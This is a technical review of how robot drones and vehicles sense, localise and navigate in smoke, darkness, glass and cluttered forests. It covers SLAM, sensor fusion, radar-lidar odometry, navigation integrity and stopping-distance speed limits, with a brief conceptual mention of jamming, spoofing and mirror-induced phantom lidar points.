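# Robustness of robot perception and navigation in cluttered, unmapped and adversarial environments

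## How a robot senses, locates itself and communicates

An embodied AI system is a machine, such as a robot, drone or automated vehicle, whose software senses and acts in the physical world. To move safely, it needs to work out what is around it (perception), where it is (localisation) and how to get where it is going (navigation). In most deployments it also needs a connection to people or other machines. Research on robustness measures how much these abilities degrade in difficult environments. An environment may be cluttered, with obstacles dense enough to limit how far a robot can see and how fast it can safely move. It may be unmapped, meaning that the robot has no prior map or only one that is no longer accurate. It may also be adversarial, meaning that someone is deliberately interfering.

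A rescue flight can involve sensing, localization and communication. Lindahl (2026), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, describes a drone that enters a burning building, where its camera image turns grey and its laser pulses scatter off airborne ash. Suppose a fire crew launches such a drone from the street, sends it through a doorway to search the corridors for people, and expects it back at the door ten minutes later.

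### What the sensors measure

The drone's camera records how much light arrives from each direction. In the standard pinhole model, a point at sideways distance $X$ and depth $Z$ lands on the image at $x = fX/Z$, where $f$ is the focal length. Because the image records only the ratio $X/Z$, depth is lost, and a one-metre box at five metres produces the same picture as a two-metre box at ten metres. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single moving camera can therefore recover the shape of its path but not its scale. A second camera or an inertial sensor can supply the missing scale. A camera also depends on the light in the building.

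Lidar illuminates its surroundings with laser pulses, times the echoes and computes distance as $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the round-trip time. The echo from a wall ten metres away arrives after about 67 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the range by 15 cm. The output is a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces the pulses hit. Radar uses radio waves and also measures the frequency shift of the echo, which gives the speed at which a target approaches or recedes. Fog and dust hinder radar far less than lidar, but radar has coarser angular resolution, and echoes that bounce off several surfaces create false targets.

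The inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains accelerometers, which measure acceleration, and gyroscopes, which measure rate of rotation. It uses no external signals, so smoke does not affect it. A receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. It needs four because it must solve for four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error. An uncorrected clock error of one microsecond would shift every measured distance to a satellite by 300 metres.

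On the street, the GNSS receiver directly gives the drone its position on the Earth, which none of the other sensors can do. Under a concrete roof the signal fades and the drone has to navigate without it, which is feasible with present equipment. In *The Unified Autonomy Stack*, Dharmadhikari, Khedekar and colleagues (2026) flew drones without GNSS through an underground mine, a forest and a ship's cargo hold, using software that combines lidar, radar, camera and IMU data.

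### Dead reckoning and its errors

The simplest way to continue indoors is to add up the IMU's readings. The software integrates the gyroscope data to get orientation, uses that orientation to turn the measured acceleration into a fixed frame, subtracts gravity, integrates once for velocity and again for position. Each integration also accumulates error. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant bias $b$, the velocity error after time $t$ is $bt$ and the position error is

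$$\frac{b\,t^2}{2}.$$

An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds, 18 metres after 60 seconds and 450 metres after five minutes. The error from gyroscope bias grows faster. A constant error $\omega$ in the rotation rate tilts the computed vertical by $\omega t$, so the software subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction and counts a part $g\omega t$ of it as motion. The resulting position error grows as $g\omega t^3/6$, so a bias of 0.01 degrees per second produces an error of roughly 62 metres in the first minute. An IMU is very accurate over fractions of a second but, used this way, is almost useless over minutes.

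So the drone also measures its motion against its surroundings. Odometry estimates motion step by step from onboard sensors, without an outside position reference. Visual odometry tracks distinctive points from one camera frame to the next, while lidar odometry finds the shift and rotation that best align successive point clouds. Each step has a small error, and these add up to a position error called drift. Drift can be very small. In *Resilient Odometry via Hierarchical Adaptation*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) walked a legged robot along a 2,966-metre route with dark stairs, glass corridors and smoke, and the estimated end point was off by 0.2 metres. This was a single run, though, and errors along the way can cancel out by the end, so the estimate may have been further off earlier in the route.

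Drift shrinks when the robot recognises where it is. *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (Cadena, Carlone and colleagues, 2016) defines simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) as the concurrent construction of a model of the environment and estimation of the robot's state within it. A SLAM system has a front-end, which turns images and point clouds into constraints ("this pose lies 0.4 metres beyond that one"), and a back-end, which finds the trajectory and map that best fit all the constraints. The most valuable constraint is a loop closure, in which the software recognises a place the robot has visited before and uses it to correct the accumulated drift. For example, the drone might fly a circuit in twenty equal legs and end up hovering at the doorway, while odometry places it one metre away. If every leg is equally uncertain and the recognition is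 precise, the back-end shifts each leg by 5 cm to close the circuit. A false recognition triggers the same correction and distorts a good map. Gammelli and colleagues note that designers would often rather miss some true closures than accept doubtful ones.

### The state estimator

The state estimator is the software that combines sensor readings into an estimate of position, orientation and speed. Most current SLAM back-ends do this by weighted least squares. For any candidate trajectory $x$, reading number $k$ leaves a residual $r_k(x)$, the gap between the actual reading and the one that $x$ predicts. The estimator looks for the trajectory that minimises

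$$\sum_k r_k(x)^{\top}\,\Omega_k\, r_k(x), \qquad \Omega_k = R_k^{-1},$$

where $R_k$ is the covariance matrix, the assumed size of the noise in that reading. For a single number with standard deviation $\sigma$ the weight is simply $1/\sigma^2$. Each reading counts in proportion to its *assumed* precision, and a good many failures come from that one word.

Suppose lidar places the drone 10.0 metres down a corridor, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the camera places it at 10.6 metres, with 0.3. Weighting the readings by their inverse variances, 100 and about 11, gives an estimate of 10.06 metres with a standard deviation of 0.095. If smoke then corrupts the lidar reading so that it falls to 8.0 metres, and the assumed lidar precision stays the same, the estimate moves to 8.26 metres. Its standard deviation is still 0.095, because in this calculation it depends only on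 the assumed precisions, not on whether the readings agree.

A consistency test would flag the two readings, because they differ by 2.6 metres and the assumed noise predicts a difference of about 0.3 metres. Many back-ends also replace the squared error with a robust loss, which grows more slowly for large residuals. This gives less influence to a reading that disagrees with the majority, but with only two conflicting readings there is no majority.

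Another remedy is to adjust the sensors' weights as conditions change. Zhao and colleagues tested this by covering their sensors with cardboard. When they blocked the lidar's side view, their software cut lidar's weight in the sideways direction to 60 per cent and raised the camera's to 40; when they covered the lidar completely, the split became 10 to 90. The software switches off a sensor whose contribution stays below 10 per cent for more than two to four seconds, thresholds that the team chose by trial. Over 600 seconds the largest trajectory error was 0.184 metres. However, a covered sensor is fairly easy to detect, and the software would have much less evidence for reducing the weight of a sensor that keeps delivering plausible but wrong readings.

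A robot's sensing, control, planning and mapping run at different rates. In Gammelli and colleagues' example of a four-rotor drone, inertial readings arrive up to 1,000 times per second, the flight controller runs about 200 times per second, the route planner runs 10 times and the 3D map updates twice. At 4 m/s, the drone travels two metres between map updates.

### Recognition, action and the radio link

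To find people, the drone uses a separate system, a learned object detector, which is a neural network that engineers train on labelled images. For each camera frame, the network outputs boxes, each with a class (such as "person" or "door") and a confidence score. The network learns to assign these scores during training, so they are not guaranteed to drop when smoke makes a frame unlike anything in the training set.

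A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "search the rooms on the left", into robot actions. Gammelli and colleagues describe VLA models as part of a shift towards end-to-end design, which blurs the boundaries between perception, estimation, planning and control. As a result, engineers may have no separate position estimate to inspect when something goes wrong. Other field systems keep these layers separate. In *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (2025), a language-model planner issues commands such as "go to" or "inspect", and conventional navigation software carries them out. Even a sensible command can send the robot to the wrong room if its position estimate is wrong.

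The radio link carries the crew's commands in and the drone's video and map out. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) lists communication as one of a robot's four basic capabilities, with sensing, computation and actuation, and includes range, delay and bandwidth among its critical parameters. How much a lost link matters depends on where the computing happens. If the estimator and planner run on board, the crew stops receiving video and map data, but the drone can keep flying and turn back. If a computer in the fire engine steers the drone, delay enters the control loop, and a drone flying at 4 m/s travels two metres along a corridor during a half-second delay. Extra drones can relay the signal from deep inside the building, but Prorok and colleagues point out that they may achieve little until there are enough of them to form a chain back to the base station.

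### Accuracy, robustness, integrity and resilience

A drone can have accuracy, robustness, integrity or resilience without having the other three. Accuracy means small error in good conditions. It differs from precision, which is repeatability, so a range finder that reads 20 cm too long every time is precise but inaccurate. Robustness means losing little performance in bad conditions. Integrity is how far a position estimate can be trusted, including timely warning when it cannot be. Resilience is the ability to recover after a disruption.

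Of these terms, resilience varies most in usage. Prorok and colleagues, who write about teams of robots, call a system resilient if it changes itself, for example by reorganising or adapting to a shock that nobody modelled, whereas a robust system withstands disturbances without changing its structure. Dharmadhikari and colleagues use resilience to cover robustness, redundancy and resourcefulness. The narrower sense, recovery, is more useful here because recovery can fail independently of robustness.

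Integrity has the most exact definition. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, define it using an alert limit, the largest error an operation can tolerate, and a time-to-alert, the longest permitted delay before a warning. A hazardous event occurs when the system declares its position usable, the true error exceeds the alert limit, and no effective warning arrives within the time-to-alert. Integrity requires the probability of this event over the whole operation to stay below a stated value.

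Suppose two drones make the rescue flight, and each must warn the crew within two seconds if its position error exceeds the alert limit of one metre. Drone A's position estimate is off by 5 cm for nine minutes. Then it enters a corridor that resembles an earlier one, its software accepts a false loop closure, and for the last minute the estimate is off by three metres while the reported uncertainty stays at 5 cm. Drone B's estimate is off by 40 cm throughout. When the smoke thickens, its reported uncertainty grows, and it stops and warns the crew. The average error is 34.5 cm for A and 40 cm for B, so a ranking by average error puts A first.

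Machine A is more accurate in good conditions, but it flies into a wall because it is not robust to a look-alike corridor. Its position error goes undetected, which is the event that integrity is meant to keep rare. Any recovery routines meant to make it resilient never run, because they start only when a fault is detected. A correct loop closure at the doorway might still repair the map by luck, but only after the machine has flown on a false position for a minute.

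A drone in flight cannot compute its own position error, since that would require knowing its true position. Warnings must rest on indirect evidence: residuals, disagreement between sensors, and models of how often each fault occurs. Engineers can use this evidence to compute a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed without warning only with a stated, very small probability. Yan and colleagues stress that this calculation can be done correctly and still poorly reflect the real operation if an assumed variance is too small or a fault is missing from the list. They also caution that a single hazardous event, though it calls for investigation, does not by itself prove that the risk was above the limit, because the requirement is a probability.

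### Natural degradation and deliberate interference

None of the disturbances described so far was deliberate, but sensor data do not always show whether a disturbance is deliberate. For example, suppose a lidar pulse leaves a car, strikes a flat roadside mirror ten metres away, bounces to a parked van six metres from the mirror and returns by the same path. The software assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it places a van 16 metres away, behind the mirror, where nothing stands. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *MirrorGuard* that every one of these phantom points is a genuine measurement of the sensor's own pulse. The point cloud could be the same whether a shopkeeper left the mirror there or an attacker angled it to put the phantom van in the car's lane.

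Even without an attacker, the problems that reflective surfaces cause for lidar have had little attention. *3DRef* (2024) presents a dataset that labels glass, mirrors and other reflective surfaces in about 48,000 lidar samples, and reports that the existing lidar datasets it surveyed had no such labels.

Developers can estimate how often fog, dust, motion blur and stray reflections occur by operating the robot for long enough. An adversary, however, chooses the place, the moment and the weakness to exploit. The attack may be jamming, which drowns a signal in interference; spoofing, which feeds a receiver or sensor a false signal that it accepts as real; or an adversarial input, which is an object, pattern or text chosen to make a learned model err. A failure rate from a thousand hours of ordinary flying is therefore a very poor guide to a flight that someone may attack. Prorok and colleagues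 describe the same pattern in complex networks, where the best designs withstand random component failures but remain remarkably fragile to targeted attacks.

Backup sensors help less when the same cause can disable them all. If a camera and a lidar each fail for one minute in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail together for one minute in a million. Joint failures are more common than this in smoke, which blinds both sensors at once, and an attacker who knows which sensors the robot carries can try to cause them deliberately.

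## Smoke, fog, glare, darkness and glass

Smoke can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time because both depend on light passing through the same air. This is an example of degraded sensing, in which a range measurement is wrong or missing, or an image lacks the detail the software needs. Darkness, glare and glass degrade sensing through other physical effects, so a sensor that copes with one of these conditions may fail in another.

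### Light in smoke and fog

Particles in the air absorb part of a beam of light and scatter part of it out of its path. Each metre of uniform fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so the fraction left after a distance $d$ is $e^{-\beta d}$, where the extinction coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly the fog dims light. It can be estimated from the visibility $V$, which is commonly defined as the distance at which a dark object keeps only 2 per cent of its contrast against the sky. Setting $e^{-\beta V} = 0.02$ gives $\beta \approx 3.9/V$, so a visibility of 50 metres corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.078 per metre.

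A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice. At a visibility of 50 metres, the share of light that returns from a wall at a range $R$ of 30 metres, compared with clear air, is

$$e^{-2\beta R} = e^{-2 \times 0.078 \times 30} \approx 0.009,$$

or about 1 per cent. If the fog becomes twice as dense, the exponent doubles, which squares the surviving share, and the same wall returns less than a ten-thousandth of the light. A lidar can therefore work tolerably in thin smoke and fail quite abruptly when the smoke thickens.

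An echo weakens with the square of the distance even in clear air. With both effects, a lidar that can only just detect a wall at 100 metres in clear air could detect it only within about 20 metres in this fog. This estimate is rough because the visibility figure applies to visible light, while lidars typically use near-infrared, which fine smoke can scatter quite differently.

The particles also scatter some light back to the receiver, which may register it as a surface. These false returns are strongest close to the sensor, where the light has weakened least. The rescue drone's point cloud fills with nearby points from smoke and loses the walls.

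A camera does somewhat better in daylight because light from the wall crosses the fog only once. At 30 metres, the wall keeps about 10 per cent of its contrast. Inside a dark building, the drone has to carry a lamp, whose light crosses the smoke twice, and the smoke nearest the lens appears brightest.

### Cameras in glare and darkness

Visual odometry tracks keypoints, which are small, distinctive image patches such as corners. Glare erases them by saturating pixels, so everything above a certain brightness comes out the same white. Darkness leaves too little light to tell a patch from noise. *Benchmarking Visual Feature Representations for LiDAR-Inertial-Visual Odometry Under Challenging Conditions* (2026) describes a substantial drop in detectable keypoints and a higher risk of failed matches in low light. Lowering the detection threshold yields more keypoints, but the extra ones are fainter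 and easier to confuse.

A longer exposure gathers more light but increases motion blur. If a drone turns at 60 degrees per second and its camera has a focal length of 500 pixels, the image moves across the sensor at about 520 pixels per second. Shortening the exposure from 20 milliseconds to 2 reduces the blur from about ten pixels to one, but the camera gathers only a tenth of the light.

A thermal camera records the heat radiation that surfaces emit, so it needs no lamp. *PL-LIT* (2026) describes thermal imaging as resilient to darkness, intense light and fog. Thermal images lack visual detail, however, which *TOM-GS* (2026) identifies as a limit on hand-designed keypoints. A corridor whose walls, floor and ceiling are at the same temperature gives an almost blank image. Most thermal cameras also adjust their gain automatically. When a flame enters the view, the camera compresses the rest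 of the scale, and a wall at constant temperature changes brightness between frames. *PL-LIT* corrects for this by calibrating brightness continuously, and it tracks lines as well as points.

A single thermal camera, like any single camera, also can't measure depth directly. *Thermal-LiDAR Fusion for Robust Tunnel Localization in GNSS-Denied and Low-Visibility Conditions* (2025) estimates depth and motion together from thermal images, so errors in one cause errors in the other and the estimates drift. To limit this drift, the software compares each image with an earlier reference image instead of the one just before it.

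Each pixel in an event camera reports changes in brightness as they happen, rather than waiting for a full frame. *Beyond RGB-D*, Ameen and Baskaran's survey of robot perception around glass and mirrors, credits this design with low delay and tolerance of fast motion and glare. But a drone hovering in front of a still wall gets almost no events, and in fog an edge may have too little contrast to trigger any. Combining event data with ordinary images and IMU data also requires careful synchronisation.

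### Radar in a smoke-filled tunnel

Radar avoids most of the signal loss in smoke. At 60 GHz its wavelength is 5 millimetres, hundreds to thousands of times the size of a fog droplet or smoke particle, so these scatter very little of the signal. *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well radar can replace lidar in a tunnel in Luleå, Sweden.

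Their radar chips have three transmitters and four receivers, giving twelve transmitter-receiver pairs. Even if all twelve lay in one row at half-wavelength spacing, a chip could separate two objects only when they were about 2/12 of a radian apart, or 1.7 metres at ten metres. In the tunnel each chip produced a few scattered points, too few to align successive scans as lidar odometry does. The software therefore had to estimate position by adding up speeds measured from the frequency shift of the echoes, and this summing causes drift. Passing pedestrians and multipath, in which an echo bounces off several surfaces, add further errors.

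A wheeled robot drove the same L-shaped route of about 26 metres in clear air, light smoke and dense smoke from a theatrical fog machine. It carried a lidar, an IMU and six radars. Its software computed five odometry estimates, one from the lidar and four from sets of one, two, four and six radars. One filter fused all five estimates, and five others each left out a different one. The software then measured the distance between the position from each of these five filters and the position from the filter that used all the estimates. A large distance means that the omitted estimate strongly influenced the fused position.

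The software calculates a band from $(\mu+s)/K$ to $\mu+Ks$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five gaps and $K$ is a tuning constant. It keeps the filters whose gaps fall inside the band. Suppose $K$ is 3 and smoke has pushed the lidar estimate so far off that leaving out the lidar shifts the position by 5 metres, while leaving out any radar set shifts it by 0.2 metres. The band then runs from about 1.0 to 6.9 metres, and only the filter without lidar falls inside it. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise report that, in dense smoke, the radar-only filter stayed within the band and supplied the estimate.

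The rule finds the estimate that differs from the others, which may not be the faulty one. All four radar sets include the front radar, so an error in that radar can affect all of their estimates and make a correct lidar estimate the outlier.

The paper gives error figures only for the run in clear air. The method's root-mean-square error was 2.17, against 2.99 for a conventional filter that fused all the inputs, a reduction of 27 per cent. (The paper states no unit, though metres seem likely.) The front radar alone did better, at 0.97, and all six radars did worst, at 3.98. All these errors are measured against the lidar estimate, which was one of the inputs. For the smoke runs, the team compared plotted paths with a route measured by tape. The plots show the lidar's position and map deteriorating in smoke while the fused path continues along the route. They support the claim that the method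 can exclude a failed lidar, but they do not show how accurate it is in smoke.

In another study, *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, the same group (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) examined the lidar failures more closely and recorded two kinds in dense smoke. On one route, the lidar kept delivering scans of falling quality, and its odometry diverged, differing from the system's output by a root-mean-square distance of 18 kilometres. On the other, the scans stopped and the position estimate froze. The group's software switches to radar if the newest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old, or if a neural network trained only on healthy scans can no longer reproduce the scan statistics. On the first route, the network triggered the switch after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the scans stopped. This study also had no independent record of the robot's true path.

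*AF-RLIO* (2025) reports position errors in real smoke, for a ground robot driving outdoors among smoke generators. FAST-LIO2, a widely used lidar-inertial system, failed immediately and had an error of 12.8 metres. The paper's system, which combines radar, lidar and inertial data, had an error of 0.55 metres. Two other radar-based systems had errors of 0.63 and 0.67 metres, so most of the gain in this test came from using radar.

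### Filtering and weighting the measurements

Software can also try to delete the false returns. One pulse can produce several echoes, for example a strong one from nearby dust and a later one from the object behind it. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a study of automated driving on building sites, found that dense dust dominates the point cloud when the lidar is set to report the strongest echo. Dust tends to return little light. In an experiment where a vehicle raised a dense cloud, low-intensity points closely matched the dust, while traffic cones and a mannequin behind it stayed bright.

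The ground behind the dust was dim too, so the filter has to identify ground points first and keep them. It may not protect other real objects. The wall in the fog example loses 99 per cent of its echo, so a threshold strict enough to remove the fog could also remove the wall. Zhao and colleagues also filter airborne particles by intensity, but as one step in a larger system.

A less drastic remedy is to keep doubtful measurements but give them less weight, by estimating the uncertainty $\sigma$ of each measurement and weighting it by $1/\sigma^2$. *MAC-VO* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to predict the uncertainty of each keypoint match, then converts it to metres. Near the image centre, a matching error of $\sigma_u$ pixels becomes a sideways error of about $\sigma_u d/f$ at depth $d$. With a focal length $f$ of 500 pixels, a one-pixel error is 4 millimetres at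 a depth of two metres and 4 centimetres at twenty metres, so the nearer point gets 100 times the weight. If smoke makes the nearer point's match five times less certain, its weight falls by a factor of 25.

On EuRoC, a standard set of drone recordings, Qiu and colleagues' system had an average translation error of 0.0024 metres per frame, equal to the best competitor's, and a rotation error about 8 per cent lower than the next best. The difference was much larger on hard simulated sequences with low light and frequent moves between indoors and outdoors. Two established systems, ORB-SLAM3 and MASt3R-SLAM, lost track on all of them, while Qiu and colleagues' system kept tracking.

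Their software also discards pixels whose uncertainty exceeds 1.5 times the median of the current frame. Because the threshold depends on the frame's own median, at least half of the pixels pass even if smoke has ruined the whole image. The filter can pick the best keypoints in a bad frame, but other software has to decide whether to use the frame at all. *MAC-I²* (2026) takes a step towards this by also predicting the uncertainty of inertial data, so that the estimator can weigh the camera against the IMU.

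Better weights matter most when measurements are scarce. *Degeneracy-Resilient Teach and Repeat for Geometrically Challenging Environments Using FMCW Lidar* (2026) compared estimated weights for the odometry as a whole with five fixed settings. Where the surroundings had no useful features, the estimated weights gave a sideways error of 0.180 metres, compared with 0.190 to 0.304 metres for the fixed settings. In feature-rich surroundings, the best fixed setting had an error of 0.125 metres, lower than the 0.142 metres for the estimated weights.

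### Training for bad conditions

Weighting needs at least one usable measurement. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Unlock Robust Spatial Perception*, points out that the IMU may be the only remaining signal when the external sensors fail, but its integrated readings drift too fast to be used alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate speed from patterns in the IMU readings, using more than 100 hours of motion data from drones, cars, legged robots and people carrying sensors. The network takes over when the other sensors fail.

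The network cut trajectory error by about 53 per cent on a legged robot, 20 per cent on a car and 11 per cent on a drone, compared with the best of four other learned models on each platform. On one handheld recording, a model trained on several kinds of platform had up to 54 per cent less error than one trained on handheld data alone. The team acknowledges that the network still struggles with motion unlike its training data. In the smoke test it first needed 45 seconds of driving in clear air, during which the working sensors supplied the correct answers. A robot that starts in smoke would not have that opportunity. The size of the gain in smoke is also unknown, because the team left the smoke runs out of its accuracy comparison after every competing system failed in them.

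Developers can also train a network directly on faulty measurements. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) does this for ghost points, which are false points that reflections create in a lidar scan. Its dataset records the full waveform of each echo, which is how the returning light rises and falls. A model trained mainly on ghosts from glass also detected ghosts from water and metal, though only example scenes show this. The method requires a lidar that outputs the waveform. Older filters compare a ghost with the real object it copies, which often fails on a moving robot because the real object is usually outside the field of view when the ghost appears.

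### Glass and mirrors

Glass can cause a lidar to report a wrong range or none, even in clear air. A clean pane reflects only about 8 per cent of the light that strikes it head-on, and if the beam strikes at an angle, the reflection goes away from the sensor. Most of the pulse passes through and returns from the wall behind, so the pane is missing from the map and the planned route may run through it. Setting the lidar to report the last echo can help in dust, but it makes this problem worse, because the last echo comes from whatever is behind the glass.

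*Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) reports that, without filtering, false reflections in a building with many windows put a four-legged robot's final position estimate off by 22.5 metres. The robot used a 16-beam lidar. The work also reports that an intensity filter that accounts for the ground improved the odometry.

Cameras have trouble with the same surfaces because an image of a pane mostly shows what is behind it or reflected in it. Ameen and Baskaran point out that networks that estimate depth from a single image can produce plausible but wrong geometry near glass. Mirrors can make visual SLAM map the same objects twice. Polarisation cameras, which measure the direction in which light waves vibrate, can reveal the orientation of a glass surface, but they add hardware and calibration work.

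*GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines a camera with lidar. A neural network marks the glass in the image, and the software estimates where the pane stands from lidar points on the surrounding frame. It then checks the pane's direction against the edges in the image, because a six-metre pane placed just 10 degrees off is a metre out of position at its far end and blocks free floor. Without this check, the number of free cells wrongly marked as obstacles rose by 75 per cent, while the share of glass found hardly changed.

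Over nine scenes and 2.1 kilometres of driving, the system mapped 82 per cent of the glass at least once with an ordinary camera view and 85 per cent with a panoramic camera. Two earlier methods mapped 61 and 44 per cent. At any moment, the new system's map contained about 17 false obstacle cells, each a metre across, compared with 290 and 85 for the earlier methods.

The ranking changes within two metres of the robot, where a missed pane is most dangerous. There, the method with 290 false cells had 98 per cent of the glass in its current map, compared with 89 per cent for the panoramic version of Guo and colleagues' system. These percentages need to be read alongside the false cells, because a map that marked every cell as an obstacle would contain all the glass but be useless for navigation. The new system takes about 0.74 seconds per image on a laptop graphics processor, so a robot at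 walking pace travels roughly a metre between updates. It also assumes flat, nearly vertical panes, and the team measured map quality but did not count collisions.

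## Moving fast among dense obstacles

Even in clear air, a robot with good sensors can collide if it moves too fast for the space ahead. The safe speed depends on the clutter there, and the number of obstacles is only one part of clutter.

### What makes a space cluttered

Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, simulated a forest with one tree, 0.6 metres thick, for every 25 square metres. *Neural-Primitive* (2026) describes a drone flight through a real forest with one 0.3-metre tree for roughly every 6 square metres. If trees of diameter $D$ stand at random with density $\rho$, a line of sight runs for $1/(\rho D)$ metres on average before it meets a trunk. That is 42 metres in the first forest and 20 in the second. For a drone 0.4 metres wide, $D + 0.4$ replaces $D$ in the formula, so the drone can fly straight for an average of 25 metres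 in the first forest and under 9 in the second before hitting a tree. The second forest, with about four times as many trees per square metre, therefore has about half the average sight distance of the first but only about a third of the average straight flight distance.

Trunks also hide whatever is behind them. Richter and Roy explain in *Towards high-speed autonomous navigation of unknown environments* that many systems assume any unknown part of the map may contain an obstacle, so they keep planned motion inside known space. The robot can then plan only as far as the first unseen space along its path, which may be three metres away even if its lidar reaches a hundred.

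Thin objects block little of the view but can still bring a drone down. *Trajectory Generation with Fast Lidar-based 3D Collision Avoidance for Agile MAVs* (2020) gives antennas and power lines as examples of obstacles that a remote pilot may perceive inaccurately. Such obstacles are also hard to detect with a camera. At a focal length of 500 pixels, a wire 5 millimetres thick and five metres away appears half a pixel wide.

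Vegetation causes the opposite error. A lidar records both a tuft of grass and a rock as surfaces, and shape alone does not show whether the robot could push through. *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (2025) reports that clouds of leaves triggered 19 aggressive evasive manoeuvres in 15 flights through a boreal forest, and that two of these manoeuvres ended in failure. Wind makes this worse because swaying branches change the map while the robot is using it.

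### The stopping-distance limit

Suppose a robot moving at speed $v$ detects obstacles up to a range $r$. During the latency $T$, the time between the measurement and the start of braking, it travels $vT$. Braking at a constant deceleration $a$ takes a further $v^2/(2a)$. The robot stops in time only if

$$vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le r, \qquad\text{or}\qquad v \le -aT + \sqrt{a^2T^2 + 2ar}.$$

For a range of 10 metres, a latency of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the speed limit is about 9.5 m/s. Fog or a bend in the path can halve the range, which lowers the limit to about 6.6 m/s. The limit falls by less than half because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Doubling the latency at the full range lowers the limit by about 0.5 m/s.

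Swerving may take less distance than braking. Moving sideways by $w$ at acceleration $a$ takes $\sqrt{2w/a}$, so the condition becomes $v\,(T + \sqrt{2w/a}) \le r$. At ten metres' range, the speed limit rises to about 18 m/s if a half-metre sidestep clears a tree. If a wall requires a five-metre sidestep, the limit is 6.6 m/s, and braking is the better choice. In clutter, a second tree may also block the swerve.

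A quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. Loquercio and colleagues therefore extended an earlier speed bound by Falanga and colleagues, which treated the robot as a point, to include the time that tilting takes.

An approaching obstacle leaves the robot less distance in which to stop. If the obstacle in the braking example moves toward the robot at 2 m/s, the speed limit falls from 9.5 to 7.7 m/s, and even after stopping, the robot is still in the obstacle's path. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) extends Falanga and colleagues' analysis to moving obstacles. It includes the time the tracking software takes to classify an object as a threat and requires a safe distance throughout the encounter.

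### A critical speed in a random forest

These limits concern one obstacle at a time. Karaman and Frazzoli (2012), in *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest*, asked how fast a bird could fly through an endless forest without ever hitting a tree. In the case they analysed most closely, the trees are disks of radius $R$, scattered independently with density $\rho$. The bird flies forward at a constant speed and can change its sideways speed instantly, up to a fixed limit.

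They proved that there is a critical speed below which an endless collision-free path exists with probability one, and above which the bird eventually hits a tree with probability one, however it plans its route. The proof starts from the fact that shifting the whole forest does not change whether an endless path exists. In an ergodic forest, where distant parts are almost independent, any property that such shifts leave unchanged has probability zero or one. A slower bird can follow every path open to a faster one, so the probability can switch only once as speed rises, from one to zero.

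Each tree has a wedge-shaped region in front of it where the bird can no longer avoid the trunk, and this wedge gets longer as the bird flies faster. Overlapping wedges from neighbouring trees create another region where the bird must hit one tree or the other. Above the critical speed, these regions block every route through the forest.

For a fast bird, Karaman and Frazzoli's formulas guarantee a path if the ratio of forward to sideways speed is below about $0.14/(\rho R^2)$, and rule one out above about $4.4/(\rho R^2)$. With one tree of radius one metre per 100 square metres, these bounds are 14 and 440, so the formulas locate the threshold only to within a factor of about thirty. Simulations with about 50,000 trees, repeated 200 times for each setting, showed a much sharper transition.

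The quantity $\rho R^2$ is also a measure of clutter. It is almost the same in the two forests described earlier, so a bird with no width would have nearly the same critical speed in both. For the 0.4-metre drone, whose half-width adds to $R$, the critical speed in the forest with thinner, more numerous trees is only about half that in the other.

The result depends on assumptions that limit its use for real robots:

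- **Endless flight.** Above the upper bound, the chance of survival falls exponentially with flight time, but a 40-metre flight can still succeed.
- **Constant speed on a flat plane.** A drone can brake for a dense patch or climb over a bush, while the model has no branches and no third dimension.
- **Random placement.** Karaman and Frazzoli cite a finding that about 30 per cent of forest inventory plots in Finland fit the independent scattering they assume.
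- **Complete knowledge.** The planner has the position of every tree in advance. This strengthens the negative result, since even perfect knowledge cannot save a bird that is too fast. It weakens the positive one, because a robot that sees only nearby trees may not find the path that exists.

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Karaman and Frazzoli (2012) studied a robot that can sense only nearby obstacles in *High-speed motion with limited sensing range in a poisson forest*. *Fundamental Limits and Practical Algorithms for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* reports that a planner using a fixed lattice of reachable states can navigate with limited sensing range. In *Theoretical Limits of Speed and Resolution for Kinodynamic Planning*, Choudhury, Scherer and Bagnell (2015) derived limits for more realistic dynamics and reproduced the original results by a different method. The existence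 of a threshold is well supported, but these formulas can't give the speed limit of a particular drone.

### Mapping first or acting directly

A map-then-plan system turns depth measurements into a 3D map, searches the map for a safe trajectory and passes it to a controller. A sensor-to-action policy replaces some or all of these steps with a neural network. Loquercio and colleagues trained such a network in simulation to imitate a planner that had the complete 3D scene and unlimited computing time. The network received only a depth image, the drone's velocity and orientation, and the desired direction. The training images came from simulated stereo cameras, so they contained gaps and noise like those of a real sensor. The network proposed three short trajectories and scored each for collision risk, and a conventional controller followed the best one.

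The team compared its policy with FastPlanner, which builds a map and then plans a path through it. On the same desktop processor, FastPlanner took 65 milliseconds per frame and the policy took 10. FastPlanner also needed two or three observations of an obstacle before adding it to the map, which filters out false depth readings but delays the response.

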